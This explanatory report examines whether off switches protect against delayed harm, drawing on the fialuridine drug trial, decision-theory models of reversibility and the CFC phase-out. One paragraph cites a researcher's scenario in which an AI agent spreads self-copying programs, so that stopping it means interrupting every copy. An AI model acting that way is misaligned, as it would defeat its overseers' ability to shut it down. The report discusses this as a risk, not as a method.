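# Reversibility and the off switch as safeguards against delayed harm

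## What stopping and undoing mean, and why delay matters

An intervention is a deliberate change to a person, a society or the environment, such as a drug, a pesticide, an implant or a piece of software. Nobody can foresee every effect of a new intervention, and people who want to go ahead often say they can switch it off if it turns out badly. Doctors have defended brain electrodes on this ground, and planners of underground nuclear waste stores have allowed for a period in which people could remove the waste. The same assurance appeared in the public debate about artificial intelligence in September 2026. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, reported President Trump's remark that we "always have something to stop them". According to RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic told the BBC that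 kill switches might have to become mandatory.

Being able to stop an intervention makes it safer to try and lets people learn from the trial. But switching it off only prevents further exposure. When harm takes years to appear, the people who will be harmed in the next few years may already have been exposed, and switching the intervention off won't help them.

### Halting and undoing

The phrase "we can reverse it" can refer to two different abilities, halting and undoing. Halting an intervention means stopping it so that it adds no further cause of harm. Undoing it means restoring the earlier state of affairs, or one as good. A factory that stops discharging mercury into a lake has halted the discharge, but the fish may stay poisonous for decades.

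Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, calls a technology fully reversible only if people can both stop its further development and deployment in society and undo the undesirable outcomes of having developed and deployed it. These conditions draw on the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's idea that a new technology is an experiment on society, in which much of the learning happens after the technology is introduced. If experimenters learn that continuing would be irresponsible, they need a way to stop and a way to deal with what the experiment has left behind. American nuclear power shows that stopping can happen without undoing, since its spent fuel remained after its expansion had halted by the end of the 1970s.

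Meeting even the first condition takes more than a switch. Bergen asks whether an authorised body would reasonably be able to change to an alternative if problems arose. That depends on money, law, habit and whether anyone has maintained an alternative, so the same machine can be easy to abandon in one country and very hard to abandon in another. Lock-in is the usual name for the bad case, in which stopping remains possible but has become so difficult that it is unlikely.

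The second condition cannot hold literally, since no one can go back in time and start over. Bergen therefore ranks four practical substitutes by how close they come. The lake will serve to illustrate them. In remediation, people remove the source of the trouble and let the system's own workings do the rest, as when clean rivers slowly flush the lake. Reconstruction also removes the source, but people then have to rebuild the earlier state themselves, by dredging and restocking. Containment leaves the mercury where it is and keeps people away from it. Compensation pays the fishermen. Containment that worked perfectly might be just as safe as removal, Bergen concedes, though still less reversible, and claims that compensation adds to reversibility deserve caution. (By this ranking, burying nuclear waste for good scores poorly.)

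The two conditions can also conflict. Equipment that destroys a pollutant improves the chances of undoing the harm, but if it is expensive enough to build, it may create its own lock-in. Bergen calls this the reversibility paradox.

### Reversible actions and reversible consequences

The word "reversible" can describe an action or its consequences, and the two are easily confused. An action is reversible if someone can halt it or take it back, even if its effects remain, while a consequence is reversible if someone can undo it soon enough and without giving up too much. A newspaper can withdraw a false report about a bank within the hour, but the queue outside the bank will keep growing. A parliament can repeal a logging law in an afternoon, but that won't restore the forest already cut down. People who offer the off switch as reassurance usually start from the true claim that an action can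 be stopped and conclude that its consequences can be undone, which doesn't follow.

Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, distinguishes revocability from reversibility. Revocability is a property of an action, measured by the cost of revoking it, which changes over time. Reversibility is the ability to maintain and restore a system's functioning. Whether a loss counts as irreversible then depends largely on substitutability. Someone who wants the same forest back will call its loss irreversible, while someone who wants only the timber and flood protection may accept a plantation.

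Scientists are often no more careful than politicians in how they use "reversible" and "irreversible". Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 research articles that made substantial use of the terms, and about three quarters offered no definition. The articles applied "irreversible" to changes, to their effects and to the resulting states. In some it meant that something could never be undone, as with extinction, and in others that it could not be undone within a period that matters to people. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's latest glossary also defines the term relative to time, so that a state is irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. The loss of an ice sheet that could regrow over many thousands of years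 is therefore reversible on a geological time scale but irreversible on a human one. A promise of reversibility means little without a time scale.

Such promises can also leave out whether anyone can control when the change is reversed. In *No going back?*, a paper on whether doctors may call brain stimulation reversible, Pugh (2019) distinguishes changes that are merely temporary from those with "full-blooded" reversibility, where people have some control over when the old state returns. A common cold is reversible only in the weak sense, because it will pass, but remedies only manage the symptoms until the immune system ends the illness. Someone who hears that a treatment's side effects are reversible will probably expect to have some control over when they end, but the effects may only be temporary.

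Pugh adds that reversibility comes in degrees, because a single procedure has many effects, and that permanence alone does not determine how much an effect matters. A scar from minor surgery and the loss of a limb are both permanent, for example, but the scar matters less.

### Latency, detection lag and committed harm

Latency is the time between a cause and the first appearance of its harm. Detection lag is the additional time until people recognize that harm as an effect of the intervention. Committed harm is future harm that will occur even if everyone stops now.

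An invented example shows how the three fit together. Suppose an intervention reaches 1,000 new people every month and injures 2% of them, or 20 people for each month of use. Six months after the first injuries appear, the people in charge recognise the cause and completely halt the intervention the same day. The two columns below differ only in latency.

| | Latency of 60 months | Latency of 1 month |
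|---|---|---|
| Month of the halt | 66 | 7 |
| People reached by then | 66,000 | 7,000 |
| Injuries visible at the halt | 120 | 120 |
| Injuries still to come | 1,200 | 20 |

The switch works equally well in both cases, and people watch for harm equally closely. At the time of the halt, 120 people are visibly hurt in each case. The only hint of what is coming is the five-year gap between the first exposures and the first injuries.

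If an intervention causes *h* injuries a month, with a latency of *L* months and a detection lag of *D* months, then at the halt *h* × *D* injuries have appeared and *h* × *L* are still to come. The injuries still to come are the committed harm, and their number does not depend on *D*. If the people in charge in the slow case had recognised the problem in one month instead of six, they would have spared 100 people out of 1,320, and 1,200 injuries would still have followed the halt. Faster detection is worth having, but it reduces only the injuries that appear before the halt, which are a small part of the total in this case.

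The simplifications behind these figures can overstate or understate the harm. Real latencies vary from person to person, and a few early cases can give warning. Some diseases become inevitable only well after the cause has begun to act, and halting before then can still save people. But successful products rarely hold steady at 1,000 new users a month. If that number doubled every year, about 106 injuries would be on the way for each visible one at month 66, compared with ten in the table, because the most recent groups would be the largest.

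In the slow case, a small first stage that lasts longer than the latency would help. If the intervention reaches 1,000 people in the first month and nobody else until month 66, it injures 20 people, and all of those injuries are visible by month 61, before anyone else is exposed. The drawback is that 65,000 others wait for years, which is serious if the intervention is a cure but harmless if it is a new food colouring.

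The first stage has to be both long enough and large enough. If it had lasted one year, no injuries would have been visible, which would have created much false confidence. With 30 people instead of 1,000, the chance of seeing no injuries, however long anyone waited, would be about 55%. It takes around 150 people to have a 95% chance of even one case, and then somebody has to connect that case with its cause.

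All of this happened, on a scale of weeks, in a trial of the hepatitis B drug fialuridine at the US National Institutes of Health. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), 24 patients took the drug for 28 days in a first stage in 1992 and early 1993. Their side effects were mild and temporary, and the investigators followed them for six months. One man died four months after his last dose, having had a gallbladder operation in between. The investigators were uneasy but did not attribute his death to the drug. The committee that later reviewed the trials called him the first unequivocal victim.

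The next trial was to last 24 weeks. For eight weeks the 15 patients reported little trouble, and in most of them the virus fell sharply. Then the side effects grew worse. On 25 June 1993 a patient who had been off the drug for 17 days was in liver failure, and the investigators halted the trial the next day. Six more patients developed severe toxicity over the following weeks. *Hepatic failure and lactic acidosis due to fialuridine (FIAU)* (1995) describes seven patients whose livers went on failing after they stopped taking the drug. Five of them died, all after the trial was halted, and two survived after transplants.

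The off switch and the investigators who used it are hard to fault. The Institute of Medicine committee found no negligence, and thought the investigators had acted so quickly because they remembered the earlier death. Halting the trial also did some good, since four patients had joined about two months after the others and none of them was among the seven. The harm was hard to detect partly because of the disease itself. A rise in liver enzymes normally signals damage, but in hepatitis B it can also mean that treatment is working, and the investigators had read it that way in the earlier trials.

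The case also complicates the advice about first stages. The earlier trial's follow-up was long enough to catch a death, but the trial had too few patients for one death to stand out, and its course of treatment was shorter than the one the investigators planned next. Taking the drug for more than two months severely harmed seven out of ten patients. The Institute of Medicine committee recommended at least six months of follow-up for drugs that may alter DNA. Before a long trial, it asked investigators to consider whether the evidence of safety justifies enrolling many patients at once. It also warned that a typical early trial, with 20 to 40 patients and a short follow-up, will miss most of the harms a treatment causes. The committee doubted that its own proposals would have prevented the deaths.

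### Five questions

For an off switch to protect people against delayed harm, several things have to be true together. Five questions bring them out:

1. Can anyone halt the intervention?
2. Does halting remove the cause of harm?
3. Does the harm show in time for halting to prevent most of it?
4. Can anyone undo the damage already done?
5. Is halting itself free of serious harm?

These five questions are this report's own test for the cases that follow. None of the authors cited above proposes them as a set, though the first and fourth are based on Bergen's two conditions. Good answers to all five would make the off switch a real safeguard, but they would not be enough to make an intervention acceptable, since Bergen treats reversibility as at most one requirement of responsible experimentation.

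Fialuridine easily passes the first question but fails the next two. Stopping the tablets did not clear the drug from the body. An early test had put its half-life at one to four hours, but a more sensitive test, ready only in the month of the disaster, put it at 28 to 30 hours. Later studies found that the drug becomes part of the DNA of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, which may be how it did its damage. On the fourth question, surgeons were able to replace the livers of two patients. The fifth question posed no problem, because the patients lost only a treatment whose effect on the virus had mostly proved temporary.

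A single "no" can defeat the safety claim, but it doesn't always. Late harm is tolerable if doctors can cure it when it appears. Permanent harm may be tolerable if it shows at once and the intervention has reached only a handful of people. A "no" to both the third and fourth questions is the dangerous combination, because even a perfect halt then leaves many people with injuries that will appear later and that nobody can repair.

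Whether an AI system can be stopped can also change during a delay. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot explains that whoever deploys an AI agent can stop it by cutting off its computing power. But if the agent has spread a self-copying program, he says, someone would have to interrupt all the copies at once, device by device.

Papernot also argues there that as institutions build AI into more of their work, cutting the computing power will stop their legitimate functions too, at enormous cost, a point that bears on the fifth question. A long delay before harm shows makes this worse for any intervention people come to rely on. In the invented example, the people in charge have to withdraw the intervention from up to 7,000 people if the harm shows after a month, and from up to 66,000 if it shows after five years. The larger group will have had much longer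 to organise their lives around the intervention, and the pressure not to switch it off will have grown.

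## How risk analysis and decision theory treat reversibility and delay

Risk analysts often describe a hazard by the probability and size of the harm, which leaves out whether anyone could repair the harm and how long it would stay hidden. Klinke and Renn (2002), in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management*, therefore score reversibility and delay as separate criteria in a list of nine. The other seven are the extent of the damage, its probability, the uncertainty about both, how widely the damage spreads, how long it persists, how unfairly it is distributed and how much public conflict it is likely to cause.

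They define reversibility as the possibility of restoring the situation that existed before the damage, for example by replanting a forest or cleaning polluted water. This makes it a property of the damage rather than of the action that caused it. They define delay as a long latency between the initial event and its impact. Delay needs its own score because the time a harm takes to appear doesn't determine whether it can be repaired. A diet short of iron takes months to cause anaemia, which tablets then cure, while a fall from a ladder can permanently paralyse someone in a second.

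Klinke and Renn sort risks into six classes named after figures in Greek myth. One is named after Cassandra, who foresaw the fall of Troy but was not believed. It covers risks whose probability and damage are both high and fairly well known, but whose harm is so distant that few people worry about it. Climate change is the standard example. Better risk calculations would not help much, since ignorance isn't the main obstacle. Klinke and Renn recommend raising awareness of the danger, building trust in those who manage it, and creating institutions and commitments that outlast short-term interests.

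That advice suits a danger that experts foresee and everyone else ignores, but nobody foresaw the danger before the fialuridine trial. Klinke and Renn have another class, Pandora's box, for damage of unknown size and likelihood that would be widespread, lasting and irreversible. For this class they recommend precaution, containment and a search for substitutes. But scoring each criterion separately doesn't show how the criteria interact, and the value of an off switch depends on that interaction.

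### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that while a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", he wrote in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

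Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted smog or the problems with leaded petrol. Today the effects are easy to see, but changing the car means also changing the many other things that depend on it.

Collingridge thought prediction hopeless at the early stage, so he concentrated on the later one. He wanted decisions whose mistakes people could find quickly and correct at little cost. This favours small units, short construction times, low fixed costs and more than one way of doing the job. According to Genus and Stirling, he found the opposite features in nuclear power, tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

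Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent and serious the mistakes will be, yet Collingridge held that such predictions are impossible early on. In 1908, for example, nobody could have set a budget for monitoring air pollution. Croy proposes, more modestly, that some of the alternatives under development should always be easy to correct. The objection is a good one in cases of complete ignorance, but these are rare. A chemist may have no idea whether a new compound causes cancer, but still know that a six-month trial can't settle the matter because cancers usually take years to appear.

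Latency makes the dilemma worse than Collingridge's wording suggests. He worried that control would become expensive and slow, but the fialuridine investigators could easily stop their trial and did so within a day, and five patients still died. People also can't just wait at the early stage until they know more. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that many effects become evident only after a technology is deployed and scaled up.

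*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) sets sixteen conditions for learning that has to happen while a technology is in use. They build on rules for medical experiments on people, such as the Nuremberg Code. Several concern stopping. Those who introduce the technology must be able and willing to stop or adapt it. They should monitor its effects, expand its use deliberately, avoid lock-in and settle in advance who is responsible for stopping it. A separate, final condition requires that harm be reversible or, failing that, that its victims be compensated.

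Someone who can promise to stop has therefore met only part of the framework. The word "willing" also matters, because an off switch protects nobody if its owner would never use it. Van de Poel presents the conditions as a framework for argument that weightier moral reasons can override, and warns against using them as a checklist.

None of van de Poel's sixteen conditions deals with latency. A company could monitor carefully, expand in stages and be ready to stop, yet still double its sales every six months while the harm takes five years to appear. Van de Poel does notice this difficulty when discussing what counts as experimental. People have learned a lot about running reactors from more than fifty years of nuclear power, but that is a very short time to test waste storage that has to remain safe for up to 10,000 years.

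### What the ability to stop is worth

Economists put a value on flexibility in two papers published in 1974. In one of them, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied whether to develop a natural area when the benefits of preserving it are uncertain. Development is permanent, but a preserved area can still be developed later. If the planner may learn more later, preservation has an extra value, now known as quasi-option value, because the planner can use the new information only if the area is still undeveloped.

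Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who replaces each uncertain future value with its average will choose the irreversible option too often. Both results hold even if the planner has no aversion to risk, as long as information may arrive that the planner could act on.

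The same reasoning gives the option value of stopping. Suppose an intervention yields 5 in its first stage. In the second stage, it yields 10 with probability 0.7 or loses 20 with probability 0.3.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The news comes in time and stopping prevents the loss | 5 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 12 |
| Nobody can stop the second stage | 5 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 6 |
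| There is a switch, but the news comes too late | 5 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 6 |
| There is a switch, but the loss is already committed | 5 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 6 |

With timely news, the switch is worth 6, the difference between the first two rows. In the last two rows it is worth nothing, however reliable it is. Without news, a decision-maker would not use the switch, because the second stage has a positive expected value of 1.

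In intermediate cases, the switch is worth 3 if stopping prevents only half the loss, and 2 if the news arrives in time on only one occasion in three. If stopping itself causes a loss of 8, because people have come to rely on the intervention, the switch is worth 3.6.

A switch that doesn't work can also do harm by leading people to start an intervention they should have declined. Suppose that the first stage yields −3 instead of 5. With a working switch, the intervention is worth 4 and is reasonable to try. Without one, it is worth −2, and a sensible person declines. Someone who assumes that a reversible action has reversible consequences will wrongly expect the switch to prevent the loss, go ahead, and lose 2 on average.

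### When a catastrophe may already be under way

The example assumes that everyone knows whether the loss is committed, but usually nobody does. Liski and Salanié (2026) start from this ignorance in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, forthcoming in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

In one model, a planner controls a stock, such as the number of infected people in an epidemic or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. The planner can raise the stock and lower it again, so the action is reversible. But if the stock ever exceeds a certain threshold, a catastrophe becomes certain, and lowering the stock afterwards does not prevent it. The catastrophe arrives after a random delay, with the same chance of striking in each year that follows the crossing. The planner doesn't know where the threshold is and learns that the stock has crossed it only when the catastrophe arrives.

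Liski and Salanié compare this to skating on thin ice. The first crack is the crossing of the threshold. The skater can turn back while the ice still holds, and how badly things end depends on the distance left to the shore when it breaks. (A real skater might hear the crack, but the planner in the model hears nothing.)

Every quiet year is therefore ambiguous. Perhaps the stock never crossed the threshold, or perhaps it did and the delay isn't over. Liski and Salanié define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that a catastrophe is already on its way, given that none has occurred so far. For a stock that rose in a single step, their formula reduces to

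legacy after *t* years = *F* e^(−*t*/*m*) ÷ (1 − *F* + *F* e^(−*t*/*m*))

where *F* is the prior probability that the step crossed the threshold and *m* is the mean delay in years. The term e^(−*t*/*m*) is the chance that a catastrophe already on its way has still not arrived after *t* years.

The formula is easier to follow with counts. If 1,000 planners each have a 20% prior chance of having crossed the threshold, 200 have crossed and 800 have not. If the mean delay is 10 years, catastrophe will have struck 126 of the 200 a decade later. That leaves 874 planners who have seen no catastrophe, and 74 of them, or 8%, still face one. The table compares this case with one in which the mean delay is 40 years.

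| Quiet years since the step | Legacy, mean delay 10 years | Legacy, mean delay 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 13% | 18% |
| 10 | 8% | 16% |
| 30 | 1% | 11% |

A period without observed harm is evidence of safety, but the strength of that evidence depends on how long the harm would take to appear. Thirty years without observed harm nearly rule it out in the left-hand column, but only reduce its probability by about half in the right-hand column. A planner who didn't know the mean delay could not tell which column applied.

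The timing of past increases matters as much as their size. If the stock rose in several steps, each step contributes its own term to the formula, and the older terms have shrunk more. Three planners with the same stock and the same clean record can therefore face very different risks. With the mean delay still at 10 years and the total prior chance still at 20%, the legacy is about 3% if the whole rise happened twenty years ago, 12% if half happened then and half today, and 20% if it all happened today.

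The formula also assumes that the catastrophe has a constant chance of arriving from the first day after the crossing, which Liski and Salanié adopt to keep the mathematics manageable. Under this assumption, even the first quiet year is informative. But many real harms have a minimum latency. If the catastrophe always came exactly ten years after the crossing, nine quiet years would leave the legacy at 20%. For such harms, the table understates the risk in the early years.

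### More caution or more fatalism

A high legacy can be a reason to pull back or, as Liski and Salanié prove, to press on. Which response is better depends on how much the planner can reduce the damage before the catastrophe arrives.

Raising the stock one more step beyond its previous maximum risks starting a catastrophe if none is under way. If one is already coming, the step can only make it worse. The legacy determines how much weight a planner gives each of these harms.

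Suppose the catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and the step has a 5% chance of starting it and a benefit of 4, ignoring discounting. With a legacy of zero, the step's expected harm is 5, so the planner doesn't take it. With a legacy of 50%, there is an even chance that a catastrophe is already coming, and the decision depends on how much worse the step would make it. If the step would add 1 unit of harm, its expected harm is half of 5 plus half of 1, which is 3, and the planner takes it. If the step would add 20, its expected harm is 12.5, so the planner refuses it and has reason to lower the stock instead.

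In their general version, Liski and Salanié compare the stock level at which a planner would stop experimenting if they knew that no catastrophe was under way with the level they would aim for if they knew that one was coming. When the second level is higher than the first, retreat would achieve little, and their fatalistic theorem applies. The planner raises the stock and finally stops between the two levels, at a higher stock when the legacy at that point is higher. In their simulated epidemic, with a planner who puts production ahead of deaths, the two levels are 50 and 110 infections on the model's scale. In a simple carbon-budget model, a high enough initial legacy leads the planner to keep emitting forever, which makes catastrophe certain.

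When the ranking is reversed, lowering the stock greatly reduces the damage, and a high legacy calls for caution. A planner who puts lives first begins with a complete lockdown, then loosens the restrictions as time passes without the damage appearing and the legacy falls. In the simulation, infections start at 230, drop sharply and eventually return to 230. By then, so much time has passed without the damage appearing that the threshold is very unlikely to lie below that level. The planner still has no evidence about higher levels and does not try them. A higher legacy lengthens the lockdown but doesn't change the final stock.

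For someone holding an off switch, the useful question is therefore how much harm stopping now would prevent. The fialuridine trial supports caution, because halting it probably spared the patients who had joined late. The argument that it is too late to stop requires evidence that stopping would help very little. People who profit from an intervention have an obvious motive to make this argument, and the theorem supports them only if they have that evidence.

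Liski and Salanié suggest that their model may explain why similar Nordic countries responded so differently to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist thought that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable, which Liski and Salanié interpret as belief in a high legacy, while Finland and Norway acted as if they could still prevent the worst. This interpretation was made after the event, without measuring what officials believed. It also appears to combine two incompatible results. A high legacy leads to laxer policy only in the fatalistic case, but the similar long-run outcomes that Liski and Salanié point to belong to the cautious case.

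### Does irreversibility favour waiting?

The 1974 results hold when the choice is all or nothing, or when benefits rise in proportion to the amount chosen. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found that when people can choose how much to do and benefits are not proportional to that amount, the prospect of learning can raise or lower the amount they choose first.

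*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) works through one of his cases, in which a firm buys machines now and hires workers after it learns the price of its product. It can't change the number of machines later. If the firm knows that this information is coming, it buys fewer machines when workers can easily replace them, but otherwise it may buy more, contrary to what one might expect.

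Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, made a related argument about greenhouse gases. Governments that expect to learn how serious the damage is can plan to cut emissions hard if the news is bad, and that possibility may justify cutting less today. The table of expected values above has the same structure, since a working switch raises the expected value of the intervention from 6 to 12 and the prospect of learning therefore makes starting more attractive. The choice with the most option value is the one that leaves people best able to respond, which is sometimes to start.

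Narain and colleagues reply that the original effect holds more widely than these examples suggest. Some conditions that earlier economists had thought necessary for it are only sufficient, so the effect can hold without them. They also redefine the effect to say that better prospects of learning should move the first decision closer to the point of greatest flexibility, which need not be the smallest investment. They argue that Epstein's firm does not violate the effect under this definition. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also defends the effect but identifies a real exception, when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

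The redefinition saves the principle but makes it somewhat less useful. "Keep your options open" is still good advice, though it no longer implies that a planner should do less. To apply it, the planner first has to know enough about the case to work out which choice is the flexible one.

A different objection is that caution has irreversible costs of its own. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that most investment spending is largely irreversible, since a firm can't get its money back. The same is true of money spent on pollution filters or on replacing a banned product. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, lists sunk investments beside global warming and altered ecosystems as irreversible changes. In later work on environmental policy, Pindyck showed that the sunk costs of acting favor waiting, while the lasting damage from not acting favors acting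 sooner.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used this to criticize the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a serious danger doesn't excuse failing to guard against it. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argues that every option may carry irreversible losses. For instance, a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and patients may die waiting for a delayed medicine.

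The best reply is that losses of the same kind can differ greatly in size. A company can recover from buying an unneeded filter, but an extinct species will not come back. Many precautions are also adjustable. A temporary limit on sales commits a society to much less than permanently banning a product and building an industry to replace it. Sunstein accepts much of this, and defends paying something to keep options open when a harm would be irreversible and better knowledge is expected. The objection does rule out counting the irreversible losses on one side only.

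Delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the decision-maker's ignorance, according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online forum post by MichaelA (2023), makes the same point but gives one other reason to wait, which is that the action may become more beneficial. The post adds that delay usually shrinks the benefits and sometimes removes the opportunity to act.

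Long latency makes this requirement hard to meet. If a harm takes twenty years to appear, observation during a five-year moratorium when nobody uses the product will reveal nothing about it. In Liski and Salanié's model, too, years without harm provide information only about levels of the stock that people have already tried. A pause is more useful if researchers spend it looking for a sign that appears earlier than the harm. A test that immediately showed whether the stock had crossed the threshold would change a legacy of 20% to either 0% or 100%, and would restore some of the off switch's value. The fialuridine investigators needed a similar early sign, but their more sensitive test for the drug was ready too late.

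## Chemicals banned after the damage had begun: CFCs and the drug DES

In the 1930s chemists introduced two products whose harms took decades to appear. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, was a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women because they believed it prevented miscarriage. Governments eventually stopped these uses. The ozone layer, which CFCs had damaged, is now slowly recovering, but the people whom DES injured before birth remain injured, and some fell ill forty years after their mothers took the drug.

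### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A layer of it in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer.

CFCs replaced refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable, and people liked them because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason they last. As NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains, CFCs circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades without degrading. In the upper stratosphere, ultraviolet light finally breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a cycle:

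Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, transfers it to a free oxygen atom and is left unchanged. A single chlorine atom can therefore destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound.

The losses are much worse over Antarctica. Each winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the ozone treaties. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the less reactive compounds back into forms that destroy much of the ozone layer when sunlight returns in spring.

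### From the 1974 warning to the treaty

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that CFCs would reach the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Nobody had observed any damage. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays later that decade, but other uses continued. By the early 1980s, new calculations suggested that the eventual ozone loss would be smaller than scientists had feared.

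Meanwhile, the ozone hole was opening. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, 100 of which would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. Before 1979 they had never observed a value below 220. NASA's lowest satellite readings over Antarctica were 194 in 1979, 173 in 1982 and 124 in 1985, when the British Antarctic Survey reported the thinning from ground measurements. Detection took about six years, even though a satellite was taking readings and a theory of the cause had already been published. The theory correctly identified CFCs as the cause but predicted the loss in the wrong place, because nobody had allowed for the reactions on polar clouds.

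Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. At first it only required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 required a phase-out, apart from a few exempt uses, by 1996 in industrialised countries and by 2010 in developing ones. Every country has now ratified the treaty. At the November 2026 meeting of its members, the head of the Ozone Secretariat said that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out.

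The off switch was a negotiated agreement, and it worked partly because stopping was affordable. Manufacturers found substitutes, so nobody had to give up refrigeration, and richer countries paid into a fund that helps poorer ones switch. The members have just agreed on 695 million dollars for the fund for 2027 to 2029, a little over half of it new money. But the first substitutes also damaged ozone, though less, and countries are still phasing them out. The next substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, contain no chlorine but warm the climate, so governments had to amend the treaty again in 2016 to reduce their use.

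### What remains after emissions end

If a gas has an atmospheric lifetime of *τ* years, the fraction e^(−*t*/*τ*) of it is left *t* years after the last emission. The lifetime is about 52 years for CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in insulating foam, and about 102 years for CFC-12, the common refrigerant.

| Years after emissions end | CFC-11 remaining | CFC-12 remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 62% | 78% |
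| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 15% | 38% |

Even if all CFC-12 emissions stopped at once, well over half of the gas in the air would still be there 50 years later. The actual halt was slower because the treaty stopped only production, and much of the gas was still inside things people owned. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) mentions old building insulation and landfills as places where the banned chemicals persist.

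A hypothetical example illustrates how much these stores matter. Suppose a batch of foam loses 3% of its remaining CFC-11 each year. Fifty years after the factory closes, 22% of the gas is still in the foam, about 45% is in the air and only a third has broken down. The amount in the air from this batch rises for about 41 years, because until then the foam leaks gas faster than the atmosphere destroys it. Collecting old foam and destroying the gas in it would shorten the wait, which a ban on new production cannot do.

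Some people also kept producing the gas. In 2018 researchers reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected, which meant that emissions had risen after 2012 although countries were reporting almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that the direct effect on ozone had probably been very small by then. The larger worry was that producers were using the gas to make foam. If so, they must have produced about six times as much CFC-11 as had escaped, and the rest would leak out later. In a simulation where such production took ten years to end, the ozone hole recovered about two years late.

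This episode counts in favour of the treaty, because scientists caught the violation by measuring the gas. If they had waited to see the effect on ozone, it might have taken decades. But the monitoring has gaps. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, but could not agree on how to run them and took no decision. They also did not agree on stronger measures against illegal trade.

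### A slow recovery

Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000, thirteen years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The deepest ozone hole on record, at 73 Dobson units, came in 1994. The substances have since fallen about a third of the way from their peak back to their level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). In their 2022 joint assessment, the organization and the UN Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continued.

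Those dates may already be moving later. A November news report, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), put the Antarctic hole's recovery in the 2070s. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), says that the executive summary of the next assessment is out and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

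One cause of delay is a treaty exemption that still lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that both assumptions were wrong. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. At current rates, these emissions would delay recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11), to about 2073.

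The 2073 date probably refers to the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, while WMO's dates, including 2040, refer to ozone. That would explain why the two dates are 33 years apart when the delay is only seven years. Greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere, which slows the destruction of ozone there, so the ozone can return before all the chlorine has gone.

Rockets could add to the delay. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* reports that average global ozone is still 2% below its level before the CFC damage, and estimates that 2,040 launches a year would reduce it by a further 0.29%.

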